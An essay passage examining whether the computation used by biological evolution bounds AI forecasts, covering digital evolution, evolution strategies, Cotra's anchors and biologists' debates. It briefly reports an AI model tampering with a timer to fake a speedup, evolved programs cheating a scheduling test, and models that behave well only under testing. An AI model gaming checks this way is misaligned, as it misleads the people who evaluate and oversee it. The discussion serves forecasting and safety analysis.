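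Recent systems have gone further by starting with much more knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to programs, and has found better algorithms for several problems. People still choose each problem and write the test that scores the answers. In January 2026, researchers at Sakana AI and MIT described an experiment with Core War, the game that partly inspired Tierra, in which programs compete for control of a computer's memory. A language model repeatedly evolved a new program to defeat all the earlier ones. The programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced, but separate runs produced programs that behaved more and more alike. In both systems the mutations come from a model trained on human code, so neither system is evidence that evolution in a computer could get as far on its own.

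### The argument that no program could do it

Some theoretical biologists think digital evolution stalls because no program can do what organisms do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue this from the idea of an affordance, an opportunity or obstacle that a creature's surroundings present, given its goals and abilities. A step affords climbing to a person but not to a fish. Stuart Kauffman, who had earlier introduced the NK fitness landscapes, has long argued that nobody can list the possible uses of things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

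1. A general intelligence must be able to discover new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. A program can work only with objects, properties and relations that its definition already contains, at least implicitly.
4. So a program can't discover new affordances, although organisms can.
5. So no program can be generally intelligent, and no simulation can produce open-ended evolution.

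Their main example is an engine block. People made it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. A program that lists the block as a paperweight can't infer that it cracks coconuts unless someone has already entered the facts that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. The researchers compare programs to LEGO bricks, which allow a vast number of combinations but fit together only in predefined ways unless someone cuts or tapes them.

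These biologists argue that organisms can do better than programs because things matter to organisms. The parts of a cell keep rebuilding one another. Enzymes, for example, help make the membrane that keeps the enzymes inside. An organism has to maintain itself like this or die, so it has needs and therefore goals, which determine what counts as useful. A program has no needs, so nothing is relevant to it unless a programmer has made it so. Jaeger (2023) develops this into a contrast between the "small world" of an algorithm, where every problem is well defined, and the "large world" of an organism, which has to work out what its problems are.

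Roli and colleagues don't discuss Cotra's estimate. If they are right, no amount of computation would let a simulation repeat what evolution did, so raising the estimate wouldn't correct it. They conclude that attempts to create open-ended evolution in artificial life will fail, but they allow that computers may develop "quite impressive and general abilities". Transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world, could therefore arrive even if their argument were sound, though not through a rerun of evolution.

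The weak point is the phrase "at least implicitly" in the third premise. Suppose a simulated world has rules for weight, hardness and impact, and contains an engine block and some coconuts. A program that tries dropping things on the coconuts will find that the engine block cracks them, although nobody listed that use. Roli and colleagues could reply that the use was implicit in the rules. But if a computer can simulate the laws of physics, every use of a real engine block is implicit in its atoms in the same sense. Even using a cutter, which breaks the rules of LEGO, is within the laws of physics. Defending the conclusion would require showing that physics can't be simulated closely enough, or that organisms do something that the physics of their parts doesn't determine.

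Tierra's parasites are a counterexample to the stronger form of the claim, that programs can't find new uses for existing objects. Ray wrote the copying instructions so that each program could copy itself, but parasites evolved, on an ordinary computer, that used other programs' instructions to reproduce. If this counts only as recombining what was already there, the claim is much weaker than it seemed.

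The argument also has a weaker version that is harder to answer. A simulation contains only the properties that its programmers included, and evolution may depend on one they left out. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and tested every candidate on a real chip. Several components of the winning circuit had no wired connection to its output but still affected the output through some other physical route. The same circuit would have failed in a standard simulation of the chip's logic, because the simulation would have left that route out. Simulating more physics can avoid such omissions, but it brings back the enormous compute totals based on atoms. The objection therefore makes a simplified world that needs less compute a riskier choice, though it doesn't prove that a rerun is impossible.

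Roli and colleagues' account of what programs lack is also doubtful. They write that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from its own history. A commenter on the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that language models have plenty of such history, in their gigabytes of trained parameters and in the text of the current conversation. Two models with different training do respond differently to the same question. Roli and colleagues mean something stronger, a system that physically makes and maintains itself, but they would need to explain why only such a system can discover that an engine block can be used to break coconuts.

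Robotics researchers tend to accept that nobody can list affordances in advance, and conclude that robots must learn them. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that receive only raw sensor data and must work out which objects are present and what would happen if they acted on them. It treats extracting useful categories from such data as a difficult research problem, whereas Roli and colleagues think no machine can do it.

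The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gives a more general reply, treating evolution as a form of learning and asking which behaviours it can reach in a reasonable time. In his 2009 model, an organism's behaviour is a function that gives a response to each situation, and fitness is how good the responses are on average. A class of functions is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to the best one without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially with the size of the problem. Some simple functions are evolvable, such as "respond if any of these signals is present" when every combination of signals is equally common. Parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of certain signals is present, are not evolvable, because a partly correct guess at which signals count does no better than chance.

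Valiant later used the word "ecorithms" for algorithms that get their knowledge from their surroundings instead of their designer. On this view, mutation and selection can be a short, fully specified procedure even if nobody can list what it will discover, because the discoveries depend on the world it runs in. This answers the claim that evolution can't be an algorithm, but it supports Sempere's objection, since an engineer who copies the algorithm also needs a world for it to learn from. Valiant's theory doesn't specify how detailed that world must be.

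AI systems provide more direct evidence against the claim about general intelligence. The evaluator METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer instead, a use of the timer that the test's designers hadn't intended. Roli and colleagues also describe the insight behind a mathematical discovery as "not algorithmic", but by 2026 AI systems running on ordinary computers had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Roli and colleagues could respond that these systems learned from text in which people had already recorded what things are for. Programs still now do what the argument ruled out, but this response does limit what they can show about evolution, because a rerun would begin with worms and have no human text to learn from.

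## Does the limit matter if engineers do not search as evolution does?

Developers train nearly all current AI models by gradient descent, which calculates how to improve a model instead of waiting to see which variants survive. They also start with an enormous supply of human writing. The amount of computation they need may therefore have little to do with the amount evolution used.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

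Yudkowsky (2021) makes this case in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In a scene set in 2006, a character argues that all the brains before modern humans performed about 10^43 operations, so human-level AI must be a long way off. Yudkowsky answers that the number is "just not a relevant fact".

His reason is that brains and AI systems use resources in very different ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation seems more sensible only because we know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

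Yudkowsky also argues that the number was predictably too high. He says re-evolving the brain appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind. Researchers gain knowledge over time and seldom lose it, so they were likely to find a method that needed less compute, even if hardly anyone in 2006 could have predicted it would be gradient descent.

Both arguments challenge the use of the anchor as an estimate. The second supports its use as an upper bound, because a number that is predictably too high is an upper limit. In his reply, Karnofsky accepts that people can reasonably reject 10^43 as a central estimate, but he can't see how it could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. An upper limit doesn't require the two methods to be similar. If someone has walked between two towns in three days, a traveller who goes by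 train need not take longer.

Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with watts. He would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more energy, if it had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's energy use, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation is a much more plausible measure than energy.

Yudkowsky's separate answer to the upper-bound reading is that a limit is worthless if the method behind it wouldn't work. He was discussing brain-sized neural networks, and suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since got much further with close relatives of that design, although they have added new training methods. Applied to the evolution anchor, his answer raises the question of whether a rerun of evolution would succeed. That depends on luck, on how genes encode brains and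 on the simulated surroundings, not on gradient descent.

An upper limit can also affect a forecast when nobody intends to use the method it is based on. Suppose a forecaster knows only that transformative AI needs between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, and gives each of the 14 orders of magnitude the same probability, about 7%. If the upper limit were 10^61, each would get about 3%, and success with slightly more computation than today's would look less than half as likely. The assumption of equal probabilities is the weak point. A tenfold reduction in computation often comes from improving an existing method, but a reduction by a factor of 10^14 usually requires a different method, and the computation it needs may be unrelated to the old limit.

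### What a gradient adds

When an evolutionary algorithm tests an altered copy of a neural network with a million parameters, it gets one score for all the changes, and that score doesn't show which ones helped. The same is true in nature, where the score is the number of surviving offspring.

Gradient descent gets much more out of each test. The training program measures the network's error, L, on some examples. It then works backwards through the network's arithmetic to find how a slight change in each parameter would change the error, a procedure called backpropagation. The resulting list of a million numbers is the gradient, ∇L, and the program uses it to adjust every parameter at once:

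θ_new = θ − α∇L.

Here θ stands for the parameters and α sets the size of the step. Working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, so computing the whole gradient takes about as much as three forward runs. The method works only if the program has access to every step of the calculation from parameters to error. Natural selection has no such calculation to work back through, since whether a mouse leaves offspring depends on owls and winters as well as its genes.

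Evolution strategies are a family of algorithms that come between the two. The program makes n copies of the network, adds a different set of small random changes, ε, to each one, and gives each a score, f. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well:

θ_new = θ + (α / nσ) × Σ fᵢεᵢ,

where σ is the size of the random changes. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that under certain conditions this update approaches the gradient as networks get larger, provided the random changes are small enough. Evolution strategies therefore find by trial and error roughly what backpropagation calculates.

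In theory, trial and error should be far more expensive. If the score responds to each parameter in a simple, proportional way, the share of the update that points in the right direction is about

n / (n + d),

for n tests of a network with d parameters. (More exactly, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient.) With 1,000 tests and a million parameters the share is about 0.001, and on a simple bowl-shaped error surface the best possible step gains about a thousandth as much as a gradient step. Matching the gradient would take around a million tests instead of three. Real networks can do much better than this, because most combinations of parameter changes have little effect on a given task.

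### Training the same task both ways

OpenAI revived interest in these methods with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which compared them with TRPO, a gradient-based method, on simulated bodies learning to move. Sarkar and colleagues later tried them on language models. The table shows results from both studies.

| Task | Gradient method | Evolution strategies |
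|---|---|---|
| Simulated swimmer, experience needed for the same score | 4.59 million time steps | 1.39 million time steps |
| Simulated two-legged walker, experience needed for the same score | 4.81 million time steps | 37.9 million time steps |
| Small language model trained from scratch, prediction error | 3.58 bits per byte of text | 3.40 bits per byte, using about 180 times as many GPU-hours |
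| Existing language model trained further on number puzzles, with equal hardware and time | 23% correct | 35% correct |

Evolution strategies do best where gradient methods lose their main advantage, which is calculating the gradient directly. In the swimming and walking tasks, the simulated world returns only a score, so TRPO also has to estimate its gradient from trials. When a language model learns to predict text, backpropagation can calculate the gradient, and Sarkar and colleagues needed more than a million altered copies to beat it. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two networks had different designs. It also doesn't show how much extra computation evolution strategies would need to reach the same error as backpropagation, because they reached a lower one.

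Gradient descent had already done the compute-intensive part of training, producing the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before evolution strategies refined it on the number puzzles. Evolution strategies also used less memory, so a single processor could run 1,024 attempts at once, compared with 64 for the gradient method. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports that for models with at least 4 billion parameters, training without gradients used less than a quarter as much memory as training with them. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models refined this way can lose earlier abilities, a problem that a previous study favouring evolution strategies had not thoroughly examined.

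In these experiments, training without backpropagation took anywhere from the same amount of compute to around 100 times as much. Even a 100-fold difference is tiny compared with the gap between today's training runs and 10^41 FLOP. However, evolution strategies are much more efficient than natural selection. They combine the results of every test, including the failures, and can score all the copies on the same task, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to the next generation and may just have been unlucky. The experiments therefore probably understate how much compute gradient descent saves compared with natural selection.

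### When a language model proposes the mutations

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, where a language model writes the mutations, selection may be doing little of the work.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much selection adds. They compared three evolutionary search systems, on five tasks, with repeatedly asking the same language model for fresh programs. Earlier comparisons had given both approaches the same number of attempts, and evolution had usually looked better. But an evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), because each request included earlier programs, while a fresh attempt used 4,000 to 6,000.

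When both approaches got the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. The other three, where it was 23 to 28%, all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. A good arrangement can be improved many times, so building on earlier successes helps. Selection also favored programs that cheated. One program for scheduling transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300, and the advantage on that task almost disappeared once Oved and colleagues excluded such programs.

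Longer searches might favour evolution more, since its scores were still rising when the comparison ended, while scores from fresh attempts had mostly levelled off. But on most of these tasks, the language model's knowledge clearly contributed more to the results than selection did.

### Learning from human text

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn cuts the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient and because developers can give AI systems a great deal of human knowledge and so "skip" large parts of evolution. Both are good reasons to doubt the anchor as an estimate, but they make it safer as an upper bound. The lower weight had little effect on his forecast. His median fell from about 2052 to 2036 mainly because he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and smaller models.

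Language models learn from text by people who had evolved brains and years of education. A model that reads how to make a lever or prove a theorem doesn't have to repeat the attempts that led to the discovery, so its training compute can leave out a lot of computation that people did earlier. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. As a rough estimate, if people took one second to write each token, and their brains performed 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumes, they performed about 10^28 FLOP just while writing. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would account for up to 10^35 FLOP, at her figure of 10^24 for a brain's first 32 years. Adding the computation for the evolution of those brains leads back to the evolution anchor.

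Language models start from human text, which evolution helped produce, so it would be misleading to say that they reach human-like abilities with trillions of times less computation than evolution used. A forecaster can reply that the text already exists and nobody has to produce it again, which is correct for predicting what developers will need. Learning from text also doesn't confine models to what people already know, since the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 had no published answers to copy. But the success of these models doesn't show that engineers could get the same results with so little computation if they had no human text.

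Pope emphasises that training also resembles the learning an animal does during its life more than it resembles selection across generations. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes natural selection as an "outer" algorithm that edits an "inner" one, the brain's. In AI development, researchers do much of the outer algorithm's work by designing networks and training methods. If a training run corresponds to a lifetime, it is more natural to compare it with the computation in one growing brain, for which Cotra had a separate anchor at 10^28 FLOP.

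### How the forecast has fared

Alexander (2022) writes in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra's original report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In his February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra's model tracks "effective compute", the computation available multiplied by how efficiently training methods use it. She expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and efficiency tripled each year, while she had expected annual gains of about 30%. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the rate she expected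 and less than 12 at the actual rate.

Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, where more room for improvement remains. John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which then predicted human-level AI in 2030.

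Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a human brain doing tasks that take hours or days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The evolution anchor therefore didn't cause the error, and it wouldn't be the reason if the corrected forecast proved accurate.

Critics replied that there is no reason to trust the average of a method that produces absurd extremes, even if those extremes cancel out. The objection is fair when the anchors are used as estimates. It is less damaging when they are used as an upper bound, which only has to be high enough.

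They also disagree with Alexander about whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a new kind of method. In 2024 developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count, while his critics see it as just what Yudkowsky had in mind. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Carl Shulman and another commenter answer Yudkowsky differently, arguing that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power soon after it becomes available. If so, a forecast based on computation could still hold when new methods appear.

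David Schneider-Joseph found a more basic problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged that the AI methods of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based largely on how other human inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, but AI methods whose efficiency triples every year improve more than a billionfold in twenty years. The evolution anchor has the same problem when used as an estimate. If AI methods were about as efficient as natural selection in 2020, then at that rate they were about 700 times as efficient by 2026.

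### Success far below the limit

Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train their best models. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If the largest training runs continued to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, those of 2026 used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, fifty trillion times less than Cotra's anchor of 10^41. The anchor assumes the methods of 2020. Adjusted for six years of better algorithms, a 2026 run would be equivalent to roughly 10^30 FLOP, still about 70 billion times less than the anchor.

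With this much computation, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They have not yet changed the world as much as Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires.

If a model trained with 10^29 FLOP does meet it, that would be consistent with the upper bound, just as a $5 repair is consistent with a mechanic's promise to charge no more than $1,000. It would show only that the bound was very loose. Only a serious attempt that used 10^41 FLOP and failed would count against the bound, and nobody can afford to make one.

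If developers built transformative AI using gradient descent and human text, with 10^41 FLOP or less, they would confirm that some method works within that budget, but not that rerunning evolution would. The biological objections about luck, fitness landscapes and environments would still be unanswered, although they would no longer matter for predicting when transformative AI arrives. They would matter a great deal if current methods stopped improving before producing transformative AI. A forecaster who still expected more computation to be enough eventually might then have to rely on evolution as evidence, and would need to know whether a rerun could succeed.

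## Which parts of the dispute can biologists settle?

Biologists can help answer whether a rerun of evolution could succeed, and they have argued with outsiders about similar questions before. At a meeting in 1966, mathematicians told biologists that evolution had not had enough trials to produce the proteins in living things. In the 1990s, a biologist told an astronomer that intelligence was too improbable to be worth looking for on other planets. The biologists had the stronger case in 1966, but the later argument that intelligence is improbable was much weaker.

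### The Wistar meeting

The 1966 meeting grew out of two picnics in Geneva, where four mathematicians and physicists described their doubts about Darwinian theory to the only two biologists present. The biologists proposed a proper debate, which took place at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. Moorhead and Kaplan's *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (1967) contains the papers and the often heated discussions.

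Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, compared the number of possible proteins with the number that life could have made. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 250 has 20^250, or about 10^325, possible sequences. To estimate how many protein molecules had ever existed, Eden imagined a layer of cells a centimetre thick covering the Earth for ten billion years. He assumed that the cells were 30% protein and that each molecule lasted one second before another replaced it. He got 10^52, although these assumptions give about 10^55, a difference that hardly matters beside 10^325. Yet this tiny sample includes every useful protein that has ever existed. Eden concluded that either useful proteins are very common, which he doubted, or some unknown regularity leads evolution to them.

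Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a mathematician at the University of Paris, made a related argument about computer programs. If someone changes a program's letters at random, he said, it jams, and the chance of seeing what the altered program would compute is less than 1 in 10^1000. Mutations also change letters without regard to their meaning, so he saw no reason why they should produce slightly different animals instead of nonsense.

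Sewall Wright, who had introduced the fitness landscape, answered Eden by comparing selection to the game of twenty questions, in which a player can identify one of about a million objects with twenty yes-or-no questions. Fewer than 1,250 questions would identify any one of Eden's proteins. Selection doesn't have to examine every possibility either, because it keeps each improvement and builds on it. Wright admitted that the analogy was imperfect. Eden replied that there are many more long routes between two proteins than short ones, and that evolution had probably not taken the shortest.

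Eden also estimated that changing one of haemoglobin's two kinds of chain into the other would take at least 120 mutations, and about 2.7 million generations even by the shortest route. The embryologist C. H. Waddington objected that this assumed that each mutation had to spread through the whole population before the next could start. In a species that reproduces sexually, many variants can spread at once, and mating combines them.

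The geneticist Richard Lewontin had direct evidence against Schützenberger's argument. Biologists knew of many enzymes that still worked after a mutation had replaced one amino acid, though some then worked best at a different acidity. When Schützenberger returned to discussing his programs, Waddington, who was chairing, told him, "We are not interested in your computers!" But another geneticist, Alex Fraser, reported that his own computer simulations of genes under selection found good answers surprisingly fast.

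Schützenberger didn't dispute Lewontin's facts, but he wanted a general principle that would explain why random changes to genes so often make sense, and nobody gave him one. Tierra and Avida later showed that random changes can improve programs, but their designers had to choose programming languages that tolerate such changes. Jennifer Lin's objection to the evolution anchor raises much the same problem, since she doubts that anyone can give a computer a space of brain designs as searchable as evolution's.

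Professional training did not determine which side people took. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had been at the picnics, told the meeting that a realistic model has to include the advantage each mutation brings, so the random assembly of proteins was not the problem. Three years later Frank Salisbury, a plant physiologist, published an argument much like Eden's.

Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space*, answered Salisbury with the word game that turns WORD into GENE. He had first used it in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), four years before the Wistar meeting. He argued that evolution depends on how many of a protein's neighbours work, however many proteins are possible. Let N be the number of proteins that one mutation can make from a working protein, and f the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. Working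 proteins then form a connected network, like the ones Gavrilets later described, if

f × N > 1.

A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, because each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids. The genetic code lets a single mutation reach only about 1,000 of these, so f has to be more than one in a thousand. The fraction of all possible sequences that work can be much smaller, because a neighbour of a working protein is far more likely to work than a random sequence is. Most four-letter English words connect to one another through single-letter changes, while eight-letter words form small, separate groups. Maynard Smith thought proteins were more like the four-letter words.

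As a "convinced Darwinist", he had originally concluded that fN exceeds 1 when there was little evidence. By 1970 biologists had found that many amino acid substitutions have little or no effect on how a protein works. At the Wistar meeting, the biochemist George Wald had said that he could hardly find a harmless substitution in haemoglobin. Biologists were therefore right to reject Eden's calculation, but they did so before they had good measurements of the quantity that mattered most. The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse also rejects the Wistar challenges, and his *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference* (2022) discusses how they shaped later mathematical arguments against evolution.

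Everyone at the meeting accepted that useful proteins had evolved, so the biologists could conclude that a calculation that made this look impossible was missing something. Forecasters have no such guarantee that rerunning evolution on a computer would produce intelligence. Lewontin also pointed out that the origin of life could have been tremendously improbable and still have happened. This is a good defence of evolutionary theory, but an engineer can't rely on an event that improbable happening again.

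### One species in fifty billion

Ernst Mayr, who had defended evolutionary theory at the Wistar meeting, later argued that the evolution of high intelligence was extremely improbable. Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, disagreed about whether astronomers should search for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr thought life probably existed elsewhere. But he estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and only one had become intelligent enough to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved scores of times, so he concluded that high intelligence is either not favoured by selection or extraordinarily difficult to evolve.

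Mayr listed eight conditions for a successful search for extraterrestrial intelligence, judged six of them improbable, and said that multiplying the six gave "an improbability of astronomic dimensions". He thought the search was popular because its supporters were mostly astronomers, physicists and engineers, who did not realise that its success depended on biology and sociology.

The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that Mayr "cannot have it both ways". Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is useful only if we can generalise from Earth, but if we can, then a planet with billions of species produces a technological one well before its star dies. Sagan also noted that a search needs only creatures that can build radio telescopes, and that such creatures might evolve by many routes. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould, Francis Crick and Edward O. Wilson had all signed his 1982 petition in support of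 searching, which said that only observation could settle the matter.

Mayr's count doesn't justify his confidence. If each species independently had a one in 50 billion chance of becoming technological, a planet with 50 billion species would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. We would also find one such species here if the true chance were one in 10^20, because we can only be on a planet where at least one evolved. The 50 billion species also aren't independent trials, since most were never candidates.

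Multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions adds little, because Mayr gave no numbers. If each had a one in ten chance, the product would be one in a million, but Sagan put the number of stars in the Milky Way at 400 billion. Several of the conditions also fell outside Mayr's field. He doubted that aliens would have sense organs suited to receiving our signals, but people can't sense radio waves either and built receivers to detect them.

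Sagan's case had weaknesses too. He argued that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", but Mayr could point to millions of species that do well without much intelligence. Sagan also drew a curve for the chance that intelligence has evolved on a planet, rising to about 50% after 5 billion years, but his only evidence for it was Earth's history.

Like Mayr, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had argued, in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), that humanlike beings were very unlikely elsewhere. Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?* presents them as two leading biologists who reached the same conclusion independently, but their reasons partly differed. According to daviddarling.info, Simpson thought that even the step from large molecules to living cells was rare, whereas Mayr considered life elsewhere probable. The evolution anchor starts long after the first cells appeared,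 so only Mayr's reason bears on it.

Other biologists were less pessimistic. Richard Dawkins, in comments that appeared in Scientific American, called humanoids "fairly improbable, but not necessarily all that improbable". Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) describes an analysis by the astronomer David Kipping, who used the timing of events on Earth to estimate odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions, but Kipping stated them, and his result is far from Mayr's "virtually zero".

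### Who knows about each premise

Whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough depends on several questions, and no single discipline has the evidence to answer them all. The table also includes the growth of computing, which a forecaster needs to estimate a date from the limit.

| Question | What biologists can contribute | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many animals lived, and which were our ancestors? | Counts of living animals, fossils, family trees from DNA | Very little |
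| What can selection achieve in a generation? | Population genetics, breeding and laboratory evolution | Information theory, for limits in bits |
| Would human-level intelligence evolve again? | Comparisons of separately evolved brains, dates of major transitions | Probability theory, to allow for our own existence |
| How much computation would a simulation take? | Which features of bodies and surroundings affected evolution | Computer science and physics |
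| Can engineers match natural selection? | How genes and development produce brains | Machine learning |
| How fast will affordable computing grow? | Nothing | Economics and chip engineering |

Even the purely biological questions may have no precise answers. Zoologists could improve the count of living nematodes, but the correction would probably be no more than about a factor of ten either way, because Cotra's range is already 10^20 to 10^22. The size of our ancestors' populations is much less certain and much harder to investigate. Geneticists can infer past population sizes from the DNA of living people, but only for the last few million years. For older animals, biologists depend on fossils and comparisons with living species. Even for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, one of the best-studied extinct animals, the uncertainty is large. Charles Marshall and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 20,000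 lived at any one time, with a range from 1,300 to 328,000.

Population geneticists can put limits on how much information selection adds to a genome, but they can't convert those limits into FLOP without deciding how to test each candidate, which is an engineering decision. For simulations, computer scientists can work out how much computation a world takes once somebody specifies it, but biologists don't know which details evolution needed. The two groups would have to work together, perhaps by removing details from small simulated worlds and checking whether the same abilities still evolved.

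Biologists could not have corrected the largest known error in Cotra's forecast, which was underestimating how fast training methods would improve. But when forecasters describe 10^21 worms as ancestors or as failed attempts at intelligence, they are making claims about biology, and expertise in computers alone gives them no special authority to do so.

The boundary is easy to cross without noticing. A biologist might argue:

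1. Natural selection did not have intelligence as a goal.
2. So the computation in animal brains is not the cost of producing intelligence.
3. So that total is irrelevant to how much computation engineers will need.
4. So human-level AI is far off.

Biologists have excellent grounds for the first statement, and the second is a fair objection to using 10^41 FLOP as an estimate. The third doesn't follow, because a process with no goal can still show that a certain amount of computation is enough. The fourth doesn't follow from the third either, because finding a flaw in an estimate doesn't make AI any further away. A biologist may have other reasons to think that AI is far off, but those have to come from evidence about AI. Massimo Pigliucci's reply to Chalmers went beyond biology when it moved from kinds of selection to the power of computers.

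### Carrying evolutionary theory into other fields

Many fields borrowed from evolutionary biology before AI forecasters did. In *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, the philosopher of science Reydon (2025) lists evolutionary economics, evolutionary archaeology, literary Darwinism and "quantum Darwinism" as examples. Reydon finds that researchers in such fields usually work with a "flattened" account of evolution that leaves out much of what biologists know. They also share little theory with one another.

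Borrowing a term such as "natural selection" explains nothing by itself, because the term gets its meaning from the theory around it. An analogy can suggest an idea, but Reydon argues that anyone who wants to use the theory to explain or predict also has to examine what exists in both fields and show that the two cases are similar enough to support the same kind of explanation.

The evolution anchor partly fails this test. Calling evolution a "search" that used 10^41 operations leaves out development, heredity and surroundings, which helped determine what the search could find. This omission matters less if a forecaster proposes to rerun evolution, since a faithful enough simulation would include whatever mattered. But the 10^41 FLOP estimate covers only the neurons, and a forecaster who leaves the other factors out of the total can't then rely on them to guarantee the result.

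Closer attention to biology can correct an argument about the motives of future AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and armies will make AI systems selfish. He relied on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more survival and reproduction than others. AI systems arguably meet all three, because models differ, new versions resemble earlier ones, and successful models get successors. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected it to produce selfish AI.

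In their reply, "The Selfish Machine" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain that Lewontin's three conditions are only a minimum, and that dogs meet them too. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and usually don't breed from aggressive ones, so most dogs are friendly. Developers similarly decide which AI models to build and release, and they generally want models that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, not simply because Lewontin's conditions hold.

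This corrects Hendrycks's inference, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which also applies to developers. Developers who select models for good behaviour in tests may get models that behave well only in tests. Boudry also claims that customers will reward safe products, but this is an economic claim, based on the history of aviation and nuclear power. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control. Boudry now takes such scenarios more seriously than he did, while Friederich worries about them less.

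Evolutionary biologists have since joined this discussion but have not addressed Cotra's number. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* describes a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They warn that AI that can evolve could be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

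Biology was especially useful here because Hendrycks's conclusion depended directly on a generalisation about natural selection. The evolution anchor also depends on amounts of computation, which biologists know much less about. Correcting the anchor's biology can show that its limit is less secure, but not what the right limit is.

### How well different groups have forecast AI

Identifying which experts understand a premise does not show who makes accurate forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, and members of the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

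Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most and still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

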